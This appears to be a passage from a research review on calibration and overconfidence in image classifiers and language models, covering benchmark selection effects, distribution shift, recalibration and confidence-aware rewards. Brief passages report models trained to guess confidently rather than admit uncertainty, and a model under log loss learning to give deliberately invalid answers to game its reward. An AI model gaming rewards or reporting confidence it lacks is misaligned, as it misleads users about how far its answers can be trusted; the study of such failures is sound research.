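Models that were not used to filter the questions provide better evidence about shared errors. One such family, GPT-Neo/J, is similar to GPT-3 but was trained on different text. In both families, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, although larger models do better on most language tasks. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues argue that a quirk in how GPT-3 handles certain wordings would probably not carry over to another family, but a misconception common in the training text would.

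Two further experiments support this. The first changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on the result. The second reworded the questions without changing their meaning, and the scores hardly moved. The models were therefore reacting mainly to what the questions were about.

In PMM theory's terms, how often people write something is usually a good cue to whether it is true, but these questions are exceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version said that the mirror would shatter. The argument that training favours calibration does not extend to truth here, because log loss rewards a language model for matching what people write. The model can therefore be well calibrated about which answer comes next in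 a text but badly calibrated about which answer is true.

TruthfulQA mainly tests whether answers are true, but its multiple-choice version also bears on confidence, because the score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and most did worse. The models therefore tended to favour the false answers, which is what misleading cues would produce. If they had merely lacked knowledge, they should have scored close to chance.

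ImageNet-A applies a similar filter to photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes and deleted those that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified correctly. They checked the rest by hand and kept 7,500. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and was not used in the filtering, got only about 2% of them right. If its errors had been independent of ResNet-50's, it would have done about as well as on the unfiltered pictures. Both networks were trained on the same ImageNet images, so it is unsurprising that the same photographs misled them.

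### Misleading information in unchanged problems

For HLE, TruthfulQA and ImageNet-A, we don't know how much of a low score comes from the testers' choice of questions. The economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident* avoids this by changing the problems instead of choosing among them. Each of its 60 graduate-level problems has two versions with the same correct answer. One version includes a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but doesn't affect the solution. Each of 38 models answered every version five times.

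The extra passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from a little under 60%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the other improved by only 0.2 points. Each problem was tested with and without the passage, so the choice of problems cannot explain the drop. However, the passages add a cue that points to the wrong answer, as misleading questions do. Accuracy fell in quite different kinds of models. Those that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

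If confidence had also fallen by 12 points, overconfidence would not have changed. The experiment did not collect stated confidence, but it asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10. They rated the versions with the misleading passage 0.18 points *easier*, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.071). This is only weak support for the paper's title. The safer conclusion is that the models gave no sign of finding the altered problems harder. Even that is little evidence of how confident they were in particular answers, because their difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

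The repeated answers also help test the error account. The passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent across attempts, but it made models with no reasoning mode slightly more consistent while they got more answers wrong. Averaging the latter models' repeated answers would mostly have produced the same mistakes.

### How strict the filter is

Not every test built from model failures is hard for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for elementary tasks that leading models still sometimes get wrong, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave each candidate question to five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The questions also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve and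 surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

HLE kept exact-answer questions that all the models failed, whereas this rule requires only a single failure. If every model has a 5% chance of error each time it answers a certain question, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent answers is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The question will therefore probably be included, even though the models answer it correctly 95% of the time.

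The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The study does not measure confidence, but at that accuracy a model that claimed to be certain of every answer would be overconfident by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Knowing that testers selected questions because models failed them is therefore not enough to predict overconfidence, which also depends on how many models had to fail and how reliably.

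A nearly perfect average can hide a weakness, in this case with images. Visual perception was involved in 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than it did on text. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often models succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same task. The top five averaged only 86%, so confidence based on a single success would be too high for someone who needs the model to be right every time.

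### Calibration error and hallucination

Scale AI takes the early HLE results, with calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%, as strong evidence that the models hallucinate, or make up plausible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) object in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that calibration error does not measure hallucination. The error is zero for a model that invents every answer and gives each one 0% confidence, and 100 points for a model that never hallucinates and is always right but always reports 0%. The HLE figure does measure whether a user could rely on the stated confidence to spot wrong answers.

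The low accuracy adds little to the case for hallucination either. The filter guaranteed low accuracy for the models of the time, and the scoring does not reward them for holding back an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests are training them to guess. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

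Training that rewards confident guesses could also explain overconfidence on HLE, regardless of which questions the organisers kept. A model trained this way may learn to sound sure when it has no usable cue, where PMM theory would predict low confidence. However, rewarding guesses does not by itself reward high confidence in them. A model could guess how many tendons a hummingbird has, report 5% confidence, and get the same accuracy score as if it had reported high confidence.

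### How much selection can explain

We can calculate the most overconfidence that the filter could produce in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose that a question passes only if this model gets it wrong. Among questions to which the model gives confidence $c$, a share of $1-c$ are errors, so the share $k(c)$ that pass the filter cannot be larger than that. Hence $c \le 1-k(c)$, and averaging over the questions that pass gives

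$$\text{mean confidence on the questions kept} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[k(c)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[k(c)]} \;\le\; 1-k,$$

where $k$ is the overall share that pass. For HLE, $k$ is about 13,000 out of 70,000, or 19%, so a calibrated filter model could be overconfident by up to about 81 points. The same limit applies to its RMS error. The four filter models had errors of 83 to 89, slightly above the limit. Reviewers later cut the 13,000 questions to 2,500, which could have raised the limit if they happened to prefer questions on which the models were most confident, but they were judging quality and did not select for confidence.

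In principle, selection could explain nearly all of the early models' overconfidence. But to reach 81 points that way, a model would have to give about the same confidence to every submitted question, regardless of difficulty. LifeEval shows that chat models such as GPT-4o do adjust their confidence for difficulty, though too little. The more a calibrated model adjusts, the less overconfidence selection can explain, as in the example where it fell from 80 points to 35. Much of the measured error probably comes from selection and insensitivity to difficulty acting together, since selection has a much greater effect on a model whose confidence doesn't fall when questions are too hard for it.

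Later models provide clearer evidence of a separate problem. On Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard, five models had between 17.8% and 20.3% accuracy, but their RMS calibration errors ranged from 34 to 71 points. ECE was therefore at most 34 points for the best calibrated of them and at least 50 for the worst. All five answered the same selected questions, which were about equally hard for them, so the difference in calibration must come from how they assigned confidence.

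The submissions that HLE's organisers rejected could help show how much of the overconfidence is due to selection. If a filter model were perfectly calibrated and its 81 points of overconfidence came entirely from the filter, it would be underconfident by about 19 points on the rejected submissions, and the two errors would cancel over the whole pool. The filter could not explain any overconfidence that remained across the pool. That overconfidence could still come from the contributors, who were trying to write questions that models would fail, so a full test of the item-selection account would need academic questions drawn at random.

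## Corrupted images and the change between model generations

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019. It is hard because they damaged all the ordinary ImageNet test images, for example with noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The labels stay the same, and every image appears at every level, so nobody has picked out the misleading ones, whereas ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a network got wrong.

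### From overconfident networks to better calibrated ones

Networks were overconfident even on undamaged images. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The modern network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for the old one. ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider. It also grew when they added batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

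They do not claim to have proved that these changes cause overconfidence, but one of their training runs fits the idea that memorising the training images also raises confidence on new ones. Late in that run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by log loss.

Temperature scaling largely corrected this on ordinary images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether the correction still works on corrupted images. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels, to ImageNet and measured the ECE of a 50-layer network on all 80 versions.

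| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.7 points | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling on ordinary images | 3.1 points | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Average of ten networks | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Accuracy and calibration worsened as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling helped, but much less than it does on ordinary images. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks worked best, but averaging lowers confidence whatever the cause of the error, so the result does not favour any of the accounts.

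*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Two then-recent designs, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Neither relies on convolution, the older method of sliding small filters across an image. Their ECE still rose with corruption, but more slowly than that of other families. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images, but better calibrated on heavily corrupted images.

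### Six networks on 97 shifted test sets

Hekler and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with a later generation of networks. They tested three older networks (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin Transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ViT, one of the new designs in 2021, is now in the older group. They tested all six on ordinary ImageNet images and on 97 shifted versions: 19 kinds of corruption at five levels each, the rebuilt test set ImageNet-V2, and ImageNet-A.

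On ordinary images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt got 86.2% right with an ECE of 9.4 points, and ViT got 81.8% right with an ECE of 3.8. The newer networks were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found overconfidence. If all of ConvNeXt's calibration error was underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 77%.

| Test set | Older networks | Newer networks |
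|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, as corruption increases | ECE rises steadily | ECE falls |
| ImageNet-V2, compared with ordinary images | ECE 1.6 to 5.1 points higher | ECE 2.2 to 3.7 points lower |
| ImageNet-A, compared with ordinary images | ECE much higher | ECE about the same, slightly lower for ConvNeXt |

The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the shifts became more severe. The newer ones generally moved from underconfidence to good calibration or slight overconfidence, but ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts.

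ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so selection probably accounts for some of ResNet-50's overconfidence there. ConvNeXt also lost much of its accuracy on these photographs, but its confidence fell by about as much. Photographs that one network misclassifies therefore don't always make a later one overconfident.

### The same direction from different starting points

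ECE ignores whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so the falling ECE doesn't show that newer networks judge damaged images better than ordinary ones. Hekler and colleagues found that shifts raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations. Suppose an older and a newer network sort images into two classes, and each gives the same confidence to every image in a set.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence score | Score after temperature scaling on ordinary images |
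|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, ordinary | 80% | 90% | +10 points | 0 |
| Older, corrupted | 60% | 80% | +20 points | +11 points |
| Newer, ordinary | 90% | 80% | −10 points | 0 |
| Newer, corrupted | 70% | 70% | 0 | +9 points |

Corruption raises both networks' overconfidence scores by 10 points. The older network's ECE rises from 10 to 20 and the newer one's falls from 10 to 0 only because the older network started out overconfident and the newer one underconfident. After temperature scaling, both start from the same score, and corruption makes both overconfident.

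Minderer and colleagues had already found this with real networks. One of their families, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on ordinary images, and its ECE fell as corruption increased. After they applied temperature scaling to all the families, ECE rose with corruption in every one. They suspected that label smoothing caused the underconfidence, and EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family trained with it. Label smoothing takes a little of the target probability from the right answer and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 10%, the target for the right class is 90.01%.

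To test this, they trained one network design with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on how corrupted the images were. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. Label smoothing had lowered the networks' confidence overall without making it match the difficulty of the images more closely.

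This may also explain the newer networks' underconfidence, but Hekler and colleagues did not test the cause. They note that separating the effects of architecture, pretraining data and training methods, which all changed between the generations, would require many controlled training runs.

On ImageNet-V2, the move towards overconfidence was probably about the same size in both generations of networks. Under heavier shifts, Hekler and colleagues found a clear difference, with only a minimal move towards overconfidence in the newer networks. The newer networks' confidence therefore does seem to follow difficulty better on badly damaged images, although part of their lower ECE comes from their calibration before the shift.

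The pattern resembles the hard-easy effect. Newer networks, like people, are underconfident on easy sets and less underconfident, or even overconfident, on hard ones. Older networks show only part of the effect, since they are overconfident on ordinary images too. With 1,000 classes, random error in reported confidence should make every network switch from underconfidence to overconfidence near 50% accuracy. That doesn't fit the older networks' overconfidence on ordinary images, or ConvNeXt, which stays underconfident even on very hard ones. The switching point seems to depend on how confident training has made each network in general, much as it did for the chat models on LifeEval.

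### Why recalibration can make severe shifts worse

Temperature scaling worked very well for newer networks on ordinary images, where it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 points to 1.6. On heavily corrupted images, it made calibration worse. It raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of corruption and by 3.4 at the fifth, compared with no recalibration. The other three recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels, and all four worsened it even on ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt benefited on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A.

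The table above shows how this can happen. On ordinary images, the newer network in the example is underconfident, and a temperature of 0.63 corrects its confidence from 80% to 90%. On corrupted images, its 70% confidence was already correct because the shift had offset the underconfidence, so the same temperature makes it overconfident at 79%.

An overconfident network needs the opposite correction, which also helps on corrupted images, but not enough. Similarly, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved the calibration of ResNet-50 and ViT on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, but made almost no difference to Swin Transformer on any of the images.

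More flexible methods didn't solve the problem. Isotonic regression and splines, which can adjust each level of confidence separately, worked better than temperature scaling on ordinary images. Their advantage shrank as the shift grew, and on the most corrupted images, temperature scaling worked better for ViT. The more flexible methods depend on the exact relation between confidence and accuracy on ordinary images, which no longer holds on corrupted ones.

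*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a network with standard training from 23.5 points to 17.2. But it raised ECE for networks trained with two methods that discourage high confidence, from 16.4 to 18.4 with label smoothing and from 14.8 to 17.8 with blends of pairs of images. Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration with older training methods. On corrupted images from a different collection, it raised the ECE of a network with standard training from 25.8 to 36.2.

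Recalibration sometimes works under natural shifts. On FMoW, a set of satellite images in which the test regions differ from the training regions, it reduced the ECE of a network with standard training from 41.9 points to 5.7. Recalibration also failed on non-image data, raising the median ECE from 9.7 points to 11.3 on a set of online advertisements in which Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the recorded details with random ones.

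One remedy is to include unfamiliar images when choosing the temperature. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and countries. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for recalibration. One texture photograph for about every ten ordinary images was enough to improve calibration under shift, even for medical scans. But on several tasks, calibration on ordinary data became worse. We would expect this if the photographs simply lower confidence in general, as label smoothing does.

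### Medical images and the effect of pretraining

If the newer networks' behaviour came from their architecture, it should carry over to other tasks. Hekler and colleagues tested this on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. These datasets are smaller than ImageNet, with 780 to about 109,000 images and two to seven classes. The researchers took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on the medical images, which is called fine-tuning.

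The ranking of the networks changed. On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT, although each pair had an old network and a new one. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because it picks up local patterns well. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three sets.

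Hekler and colleagues then applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin photographs. ECE now rose with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE, and BEiT's rose the least. The architectures were the same as before, so they conclude that the unusual pattern on ImageNet came from how the networks were trained, especially from extensive pretraining on similar images. Fine-tuning may also have removed the underconfidence that made the pattern possible.

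Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence that newer designs don't avoid the problem. They fine-tuned three pretrained transformers on CIFAR-100 and tested them on corrupted versions of the same images.

| Network | ECE on ordinary images | ECE on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 3.3 points | 9.8 points |
| DeiT-Small | 3.1 points | 10.5 points |
| Swin-Tiny | 2.9 points | 14.2 points |

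Two studies report seemingly conflicting results on whether pretraining improves calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks with extensive pretraining were consistently better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and traced the advantage to the pretraining rather than to the networks' size. Minderer and colleagues increased the pretraining data for one design from 1.3 million to 300 million images, and its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.9 points. But they measured this on ordinary ImageNet images, on which all the versions had ample training. Pretraining could still help when a task has little data of its own or when the images change.

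### Which image features cause the overconfidence?

In PMM theory's terms, images contain many cues that can become outdated. The 2026 study *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* lists texture, colour and background among the features that can predict the right class in training but fail once they no longer go with the object. For instance, a network may learn that a certain fur texture nearly always means "cat", but noise or blur can change that texture in a picture of a cat.

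Zhang and colleagues blame high-frequency patterns, fine details such as texture and grain. Their method divides some of the training images into blocks of eight by eight pixels, removes much of the fine detail in each block, and reassembles the image. This encourages the network to rely on shape. To protect calibration on ordinary images, they also remove the part of any training step that would make it worse. They tested the two techniques separately on CIFAR-100.

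| Training | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration restriction only | 3.0 points | 27.5 points | 51.1% |
| Detail removal only | 11.7 points | 9.7 points | 51.1% |
| Both | 2.8 points | 10.5 points | 50.9% |

The network in the middle row resembles the newer networks of Hekler and colleagues. Removing detail tends to make a network underconfident on ordinary images, and that underconfidence could explain its low ECE on corrupted ones. The other two rows are more informative because their networks were almost equally well calibrated on ordinary images and equally accurate on corrupted ones. The network trained with less fine detail still had an ECE 17 points lower under corruption, so relying on fine detail seems to cause much of the overconfidence in this case.

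The network may also have done better partly because the test images looked familiar. The method removes detail essentially by JPEG compression, which is one of the standard corruptions, and other corruptions blur the image in a similar way. This objection applies less to natural shifts, where the combined method also beat the restriction alone, though by less. ECE was 1.1 points instead of 2.6 on tissue slides from a new hospital, and 2.6 instead of 6.1 on wildlife photographs from new cameras.

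*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines tasks in which texture distinguishes the classes. The harmful cues there were coarse patterns, such as gradual changes in brightness, rather than fine detail. Fog strongly alters these patterns and lowered accuracy by up to 70%. Removing the patterns before training restored up to 40%. The experiment measured accuracy rather than confidence, but it suggests that the misleading cue depends on both the task and the corruption.

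### Equal losses of accuracy, unequal losses of confidence

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares corruption with subtype shift, which is less visible. In a subtype shift, the classes stay the same but the test contains kinds of object that were missing from training, as when a network that has learned "dog" from some breeds is tested on others. For each dataset, the researchers increased each corruption until it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. They then averaged over every corruption that could lower accuracy that much, so the result does not depend on the choice of a single corruption.

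Corruption lowered mean confidence by 17.3 points, but the new subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. Accuracy fell equally in both cases, so the subtype shift added 7.4 points more overconfidence than corruption did. Difficulty alone therefore cannot determine how overconfident a network becomes.

PMM theory's distinction between missing and misleading cues may explain the difference. If blur removes the fur texture, the network loses a cue, and its confidence should fall. If an unfamiliar breed of dog has a texture that the network associates with cats, the cue is present but misleading, and confidence should stay high. Corruptions probably both remove cues and create misleading ones, because noise can produce false textures. The experiment did not identify the cues, so this remains a hypothesis.

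### Outdated cues or insufficient adjustment?

The item-selection account, in its strict form, cannot explain overconfidence on ImageNet-C, because nobody removed the images that the networks got right. The account could be broadened to include the selection of corruptions, since the makers could have chosen harmless ones. But it would then cover any harmful shift and would no longer differ from the claim that the environment has changed.

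PMM theory can explain that case by outdated cue validities. Corruption doesn't change the right label for a photograph, but it makes a given texture a less reliable cue to that label, and the network still uses the probability it learned from clean images. The experiment with fine detail supports this explanation, because changing which cues the network learned greatly reduced its overconfidence.

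These networks give the same confidence each time they receive the same image, so noise in the evidence is a more plausible cause than random error in the reports. Minderer and colleagues point out that noise in a model's predictions would increase both its errors and its miscalibration. The network chooses the class with the highest logit, and the highest of 1,000 noisy logits is often one that noise has pushed up. A network that had learned how noisy its evidence was could allow for this, as in the graph theory, but the networks tested on ImageNet-C had mostly learned from clean images.

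The insufficient-adjustment account also fits the main result, since confidence falls when images get worse, but not enough. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) reports something similar for the confidence that GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude stated when answering questions about noisy, blurred and compressed images. Most of their confidence figures were high, even on the harder set of questions. These counts do not show how far confidence fell from clean to damaged images, so they are weak evidence of insufficient adjustment.

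The two explanations make different predictions about familiar data. To tell them apart, one could train a network on damaged images and test it on new images with the same damage. It should still be overconfident on the most damaged images only if it neglects image quality in general.

Zhang and colleagues' results for AugMix, a method that trains networks on mixtures of altered images, come fairly close to this test. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AugMix reduced ECE from 23.5 points to 11.0 and raised accuracy from 74% to 82%. On tissue slides from a new hospital, which differ from the training slides in other ways, it raised ECE from 12.2 to 17.0 and lowered accuracy from 87% to 71%. AugMix therefore helped with changes similar to its own alterations and did harm with different ones, as the outdated-cue explanation predicts. But its alterations are not the same as the test corruptions,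 and 11 points of ECE remained on the corrupted images, so some general neglect of image quality is still possible.

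## Language models trained to state confidence, then moved to new tasks

Some language models learn to report confidence in a separate training stage, on questions that researchers choose and record. Those questions are the closest thing these models have to a reference class in PMM theory, and researchers know them much better than they know the cues an image network learns from its photographs.

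During this training, a model may learn signs that its answer is right, such as a short calculation or a familiar name. These signs work like the soccer cue did for the German students. PMM theory therefore predicts that the model will be overconfident on a new task where the signs are less reliable than in training, and underconfident where they are more reliable.

None of the studies below measured such signs directly. Accuracy is the best available substitute, since the signs are probably less reliable on tasks that are harder for the model. But with this substitute, the insufficient-adjustment account makes the same prediction. Random error alone would make a model overconfident below about 50% accuracy and underconfident above it, whatever the training questions were.

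### Arithmetic and trivia

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to write a percentage after its answers to addition and subtraction problems. The target was its accuracy on that type of problem, so if it got 30% of a type right, it was trained to write "30%" after every answer of that type. They then tested it on an easier set, with questions such as "Name any prime number below 208", and on a harder set of multiplication and division problems. The scores they report for always stating the same confidence imply accuracies of about 26% in training, 57% on the easier set and 18% on the harder one.

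GPT-3 was underconfident on the easier set. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its answers being right more often there than in training, which is the explanation PMM theory would suggest. Its calibration error was 16 points, whereas a model that always reported 26% would have been off by 31. If its mean confidence in training was also about 26%, its confidence must have risen by at least about 15 points, a little under half of the rise in accuracy. On the harder set, the error was 19 points, but without the mean confidence we can't tell whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

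Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied whether a model can predict its success before answering. They had models answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained an extra output to predict the share of right answers. The largest models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks, such as arithmetic and completing stories, the models were often poorly calibrated and mostly underconfident.

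The largest model was mostly underconfident on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, when trained only on trivia, but overconfident when also trained on arithmetic, stories and computer code. The test problems were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the reversal. This is strong evidence that a model's confidence depends on the questions it was trained on.

But the result also shows that accuracy is an imperfect substitute for the reliability of signs. The model was less accurate on GSM8k than on the other tasks, so we would have expected overconfidence there after training on trivia too. A long mathematics problem may look unlike any trivia question the model could answer. PMM theory allows for this explanation, but only after the fact.

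The learned confidence seems to reflect how hard a question is in general more than whether a particular model can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. The first model's mean confidence was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the second got right. Confidence could also respond to a kind of evidence that was absent from training. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, a model gave an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. This rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article about the Idaho hall of fame was placed before the question.

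### Calibration lost in post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model's token probabilities generally matched its accuracy before post-training but were clearly worse calibrated afterwards. This loss of calibration may look like another effect of distribution shift, but both versions answered the same selection of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

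The training objective changed while the questions stayed the same. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text under log loss, which penalises miscalibrated probabilities. GPT-4's post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes responses more likely if people prefer them. If the response is "C", people see the same letter whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 95%, so their ratings don't directly train the model to keep that probability accurate.

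Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in three versions of one model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were both trained with proper losses, and both were better calibrated than a third version, which was trained further to favour the preferred response in pairs. Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple temperature adjustment made their own RLHF models fairly well calibrated on several tests. RLHF had therefore mostly rescaled the probabilities, and they were still informative about which answers were right.

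A change in format could also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* points out that earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in chat format, so that format might partly explain the models' poor calibration.

GPT-4's calibration curves also cannot provide an overconfidence score, because they include the model's confidence in all four options of each question, not just the one it chose. The four probabilities add up to about 100% and one of the four options is right, so mean confidence and the proportion correct are both about 25%, however badly calibrated the model is.

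### Rewards for calibration

If post-training damages calibration because the reward ignores it, a different reward might help. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the model's stated confidence $q$:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore gains both from honest confidence and from better answers.

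Log loss would not work as reliably here. A model with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.31 on average for an honest attempt, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with log loss learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, resulting in zero calibration error and zero accuracy.

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions. They trained another copy on mathematics problems, then tested both on other tasks.

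| Test | Accuracy, HotpotQA training | ECE | Accuracy, mathematics training | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions like those in training | 44.4% | 8 points | 68.7% | 5 points |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 34 points | 12.0% | 54 points |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 16 points | 43.3% | 10 points |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 6 points | 61.0% | 10 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 30 points | 90.1% | 34 points |

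The paper doesn't give mean confidence, but the direction of the error can be inferred when accuracy is very high or very low. A model that is right 91% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9 points, so an ECE of 30 on CommonsenseQA must be mostly underconfidence. By the same reasoning, the errors on SimpleQA must be mostly overconfidence. So both copies were overconfident on a task much harder than their training and underconfident on a much easier one, as predicted. On GPQA and TriviaQA, the error could be in either direction.

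The size of the errors fits less well. The copy trained on mathematics had been right more often in training, so it should have been more overconfident on SimpleQA and less underconfident on CommonsenseQA. Its ECE was 20 points higher on SimpleQA, as expected, but also slightly higher on CommonsenseQA, where it should have been lower.

Another copy, trained on HotpotQA and rewarded only for correct answers, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of just 9 points on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues attribute this to coincidence. The copy reported confidence between 85% and 100% on every task, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA happened to be 91%. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 88 points.

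They also ran the kind of averaging test that the error account requires. They had the copy trained for calibration on HotpotQA assess the same answer several times, then averaged its confidences. Calibration improved only modestly because most of the repeated confidences were close together, so random error between reports was not the main problem.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. Each figure has its own target. Suppose a model attempts a problem 32 times and gets it right 24 times. The target before reasoning is 75% in every attempt, because the model has seen only the question. The target after answering is 100% in the 24 successful attempts and 0% in the other eight. The reward for each attempt is

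$$R = c + f + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{before}}-s)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeeded and $f$ is 1 if the response has the required format. Training starts with a period in which only the first confidence and the format earn rewards. Without it, the first confidence soon settled on a handful of values.

The training set contains about 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had solved each problem at most 70% of the time. Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters (7B and 30B). They report mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so weighting these figures by accuracy gives the overall means. In the table, the overconfidence score and ECE refer to confidence after answering.

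| Model and test | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | −0.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 51.7% | 43.0% | +4.8 points | 9.3 points |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 59.4% | 71.2% | +8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 37.5% | 34.5% | +29.5 points | 29.6 points |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 93.2% | 82.7% | +1.0 points | 2.2 points |
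| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 88.9% | 58.8% | +0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 89.3% | 68.0% | +11.0 points | 11.1 points |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 87.6% | 44.7% | +39.8 points | 39.9 points |

When they stated their confidence after answering, both models were well calibrated on new mathematics problems and overconfident on the three other tests, which were harder for them. The mathematics results may slightly overstate calibration, because the team used the same test to choose which version of each model to keep. All six errors on the harder tests are in the predicted direction, although the 30B model's error on GPQA is too small to be strong evidence. Random error alone cannot explain the overconfidence on TriviaQA, because both models were right more than half the time and random error would have made them underconfident.

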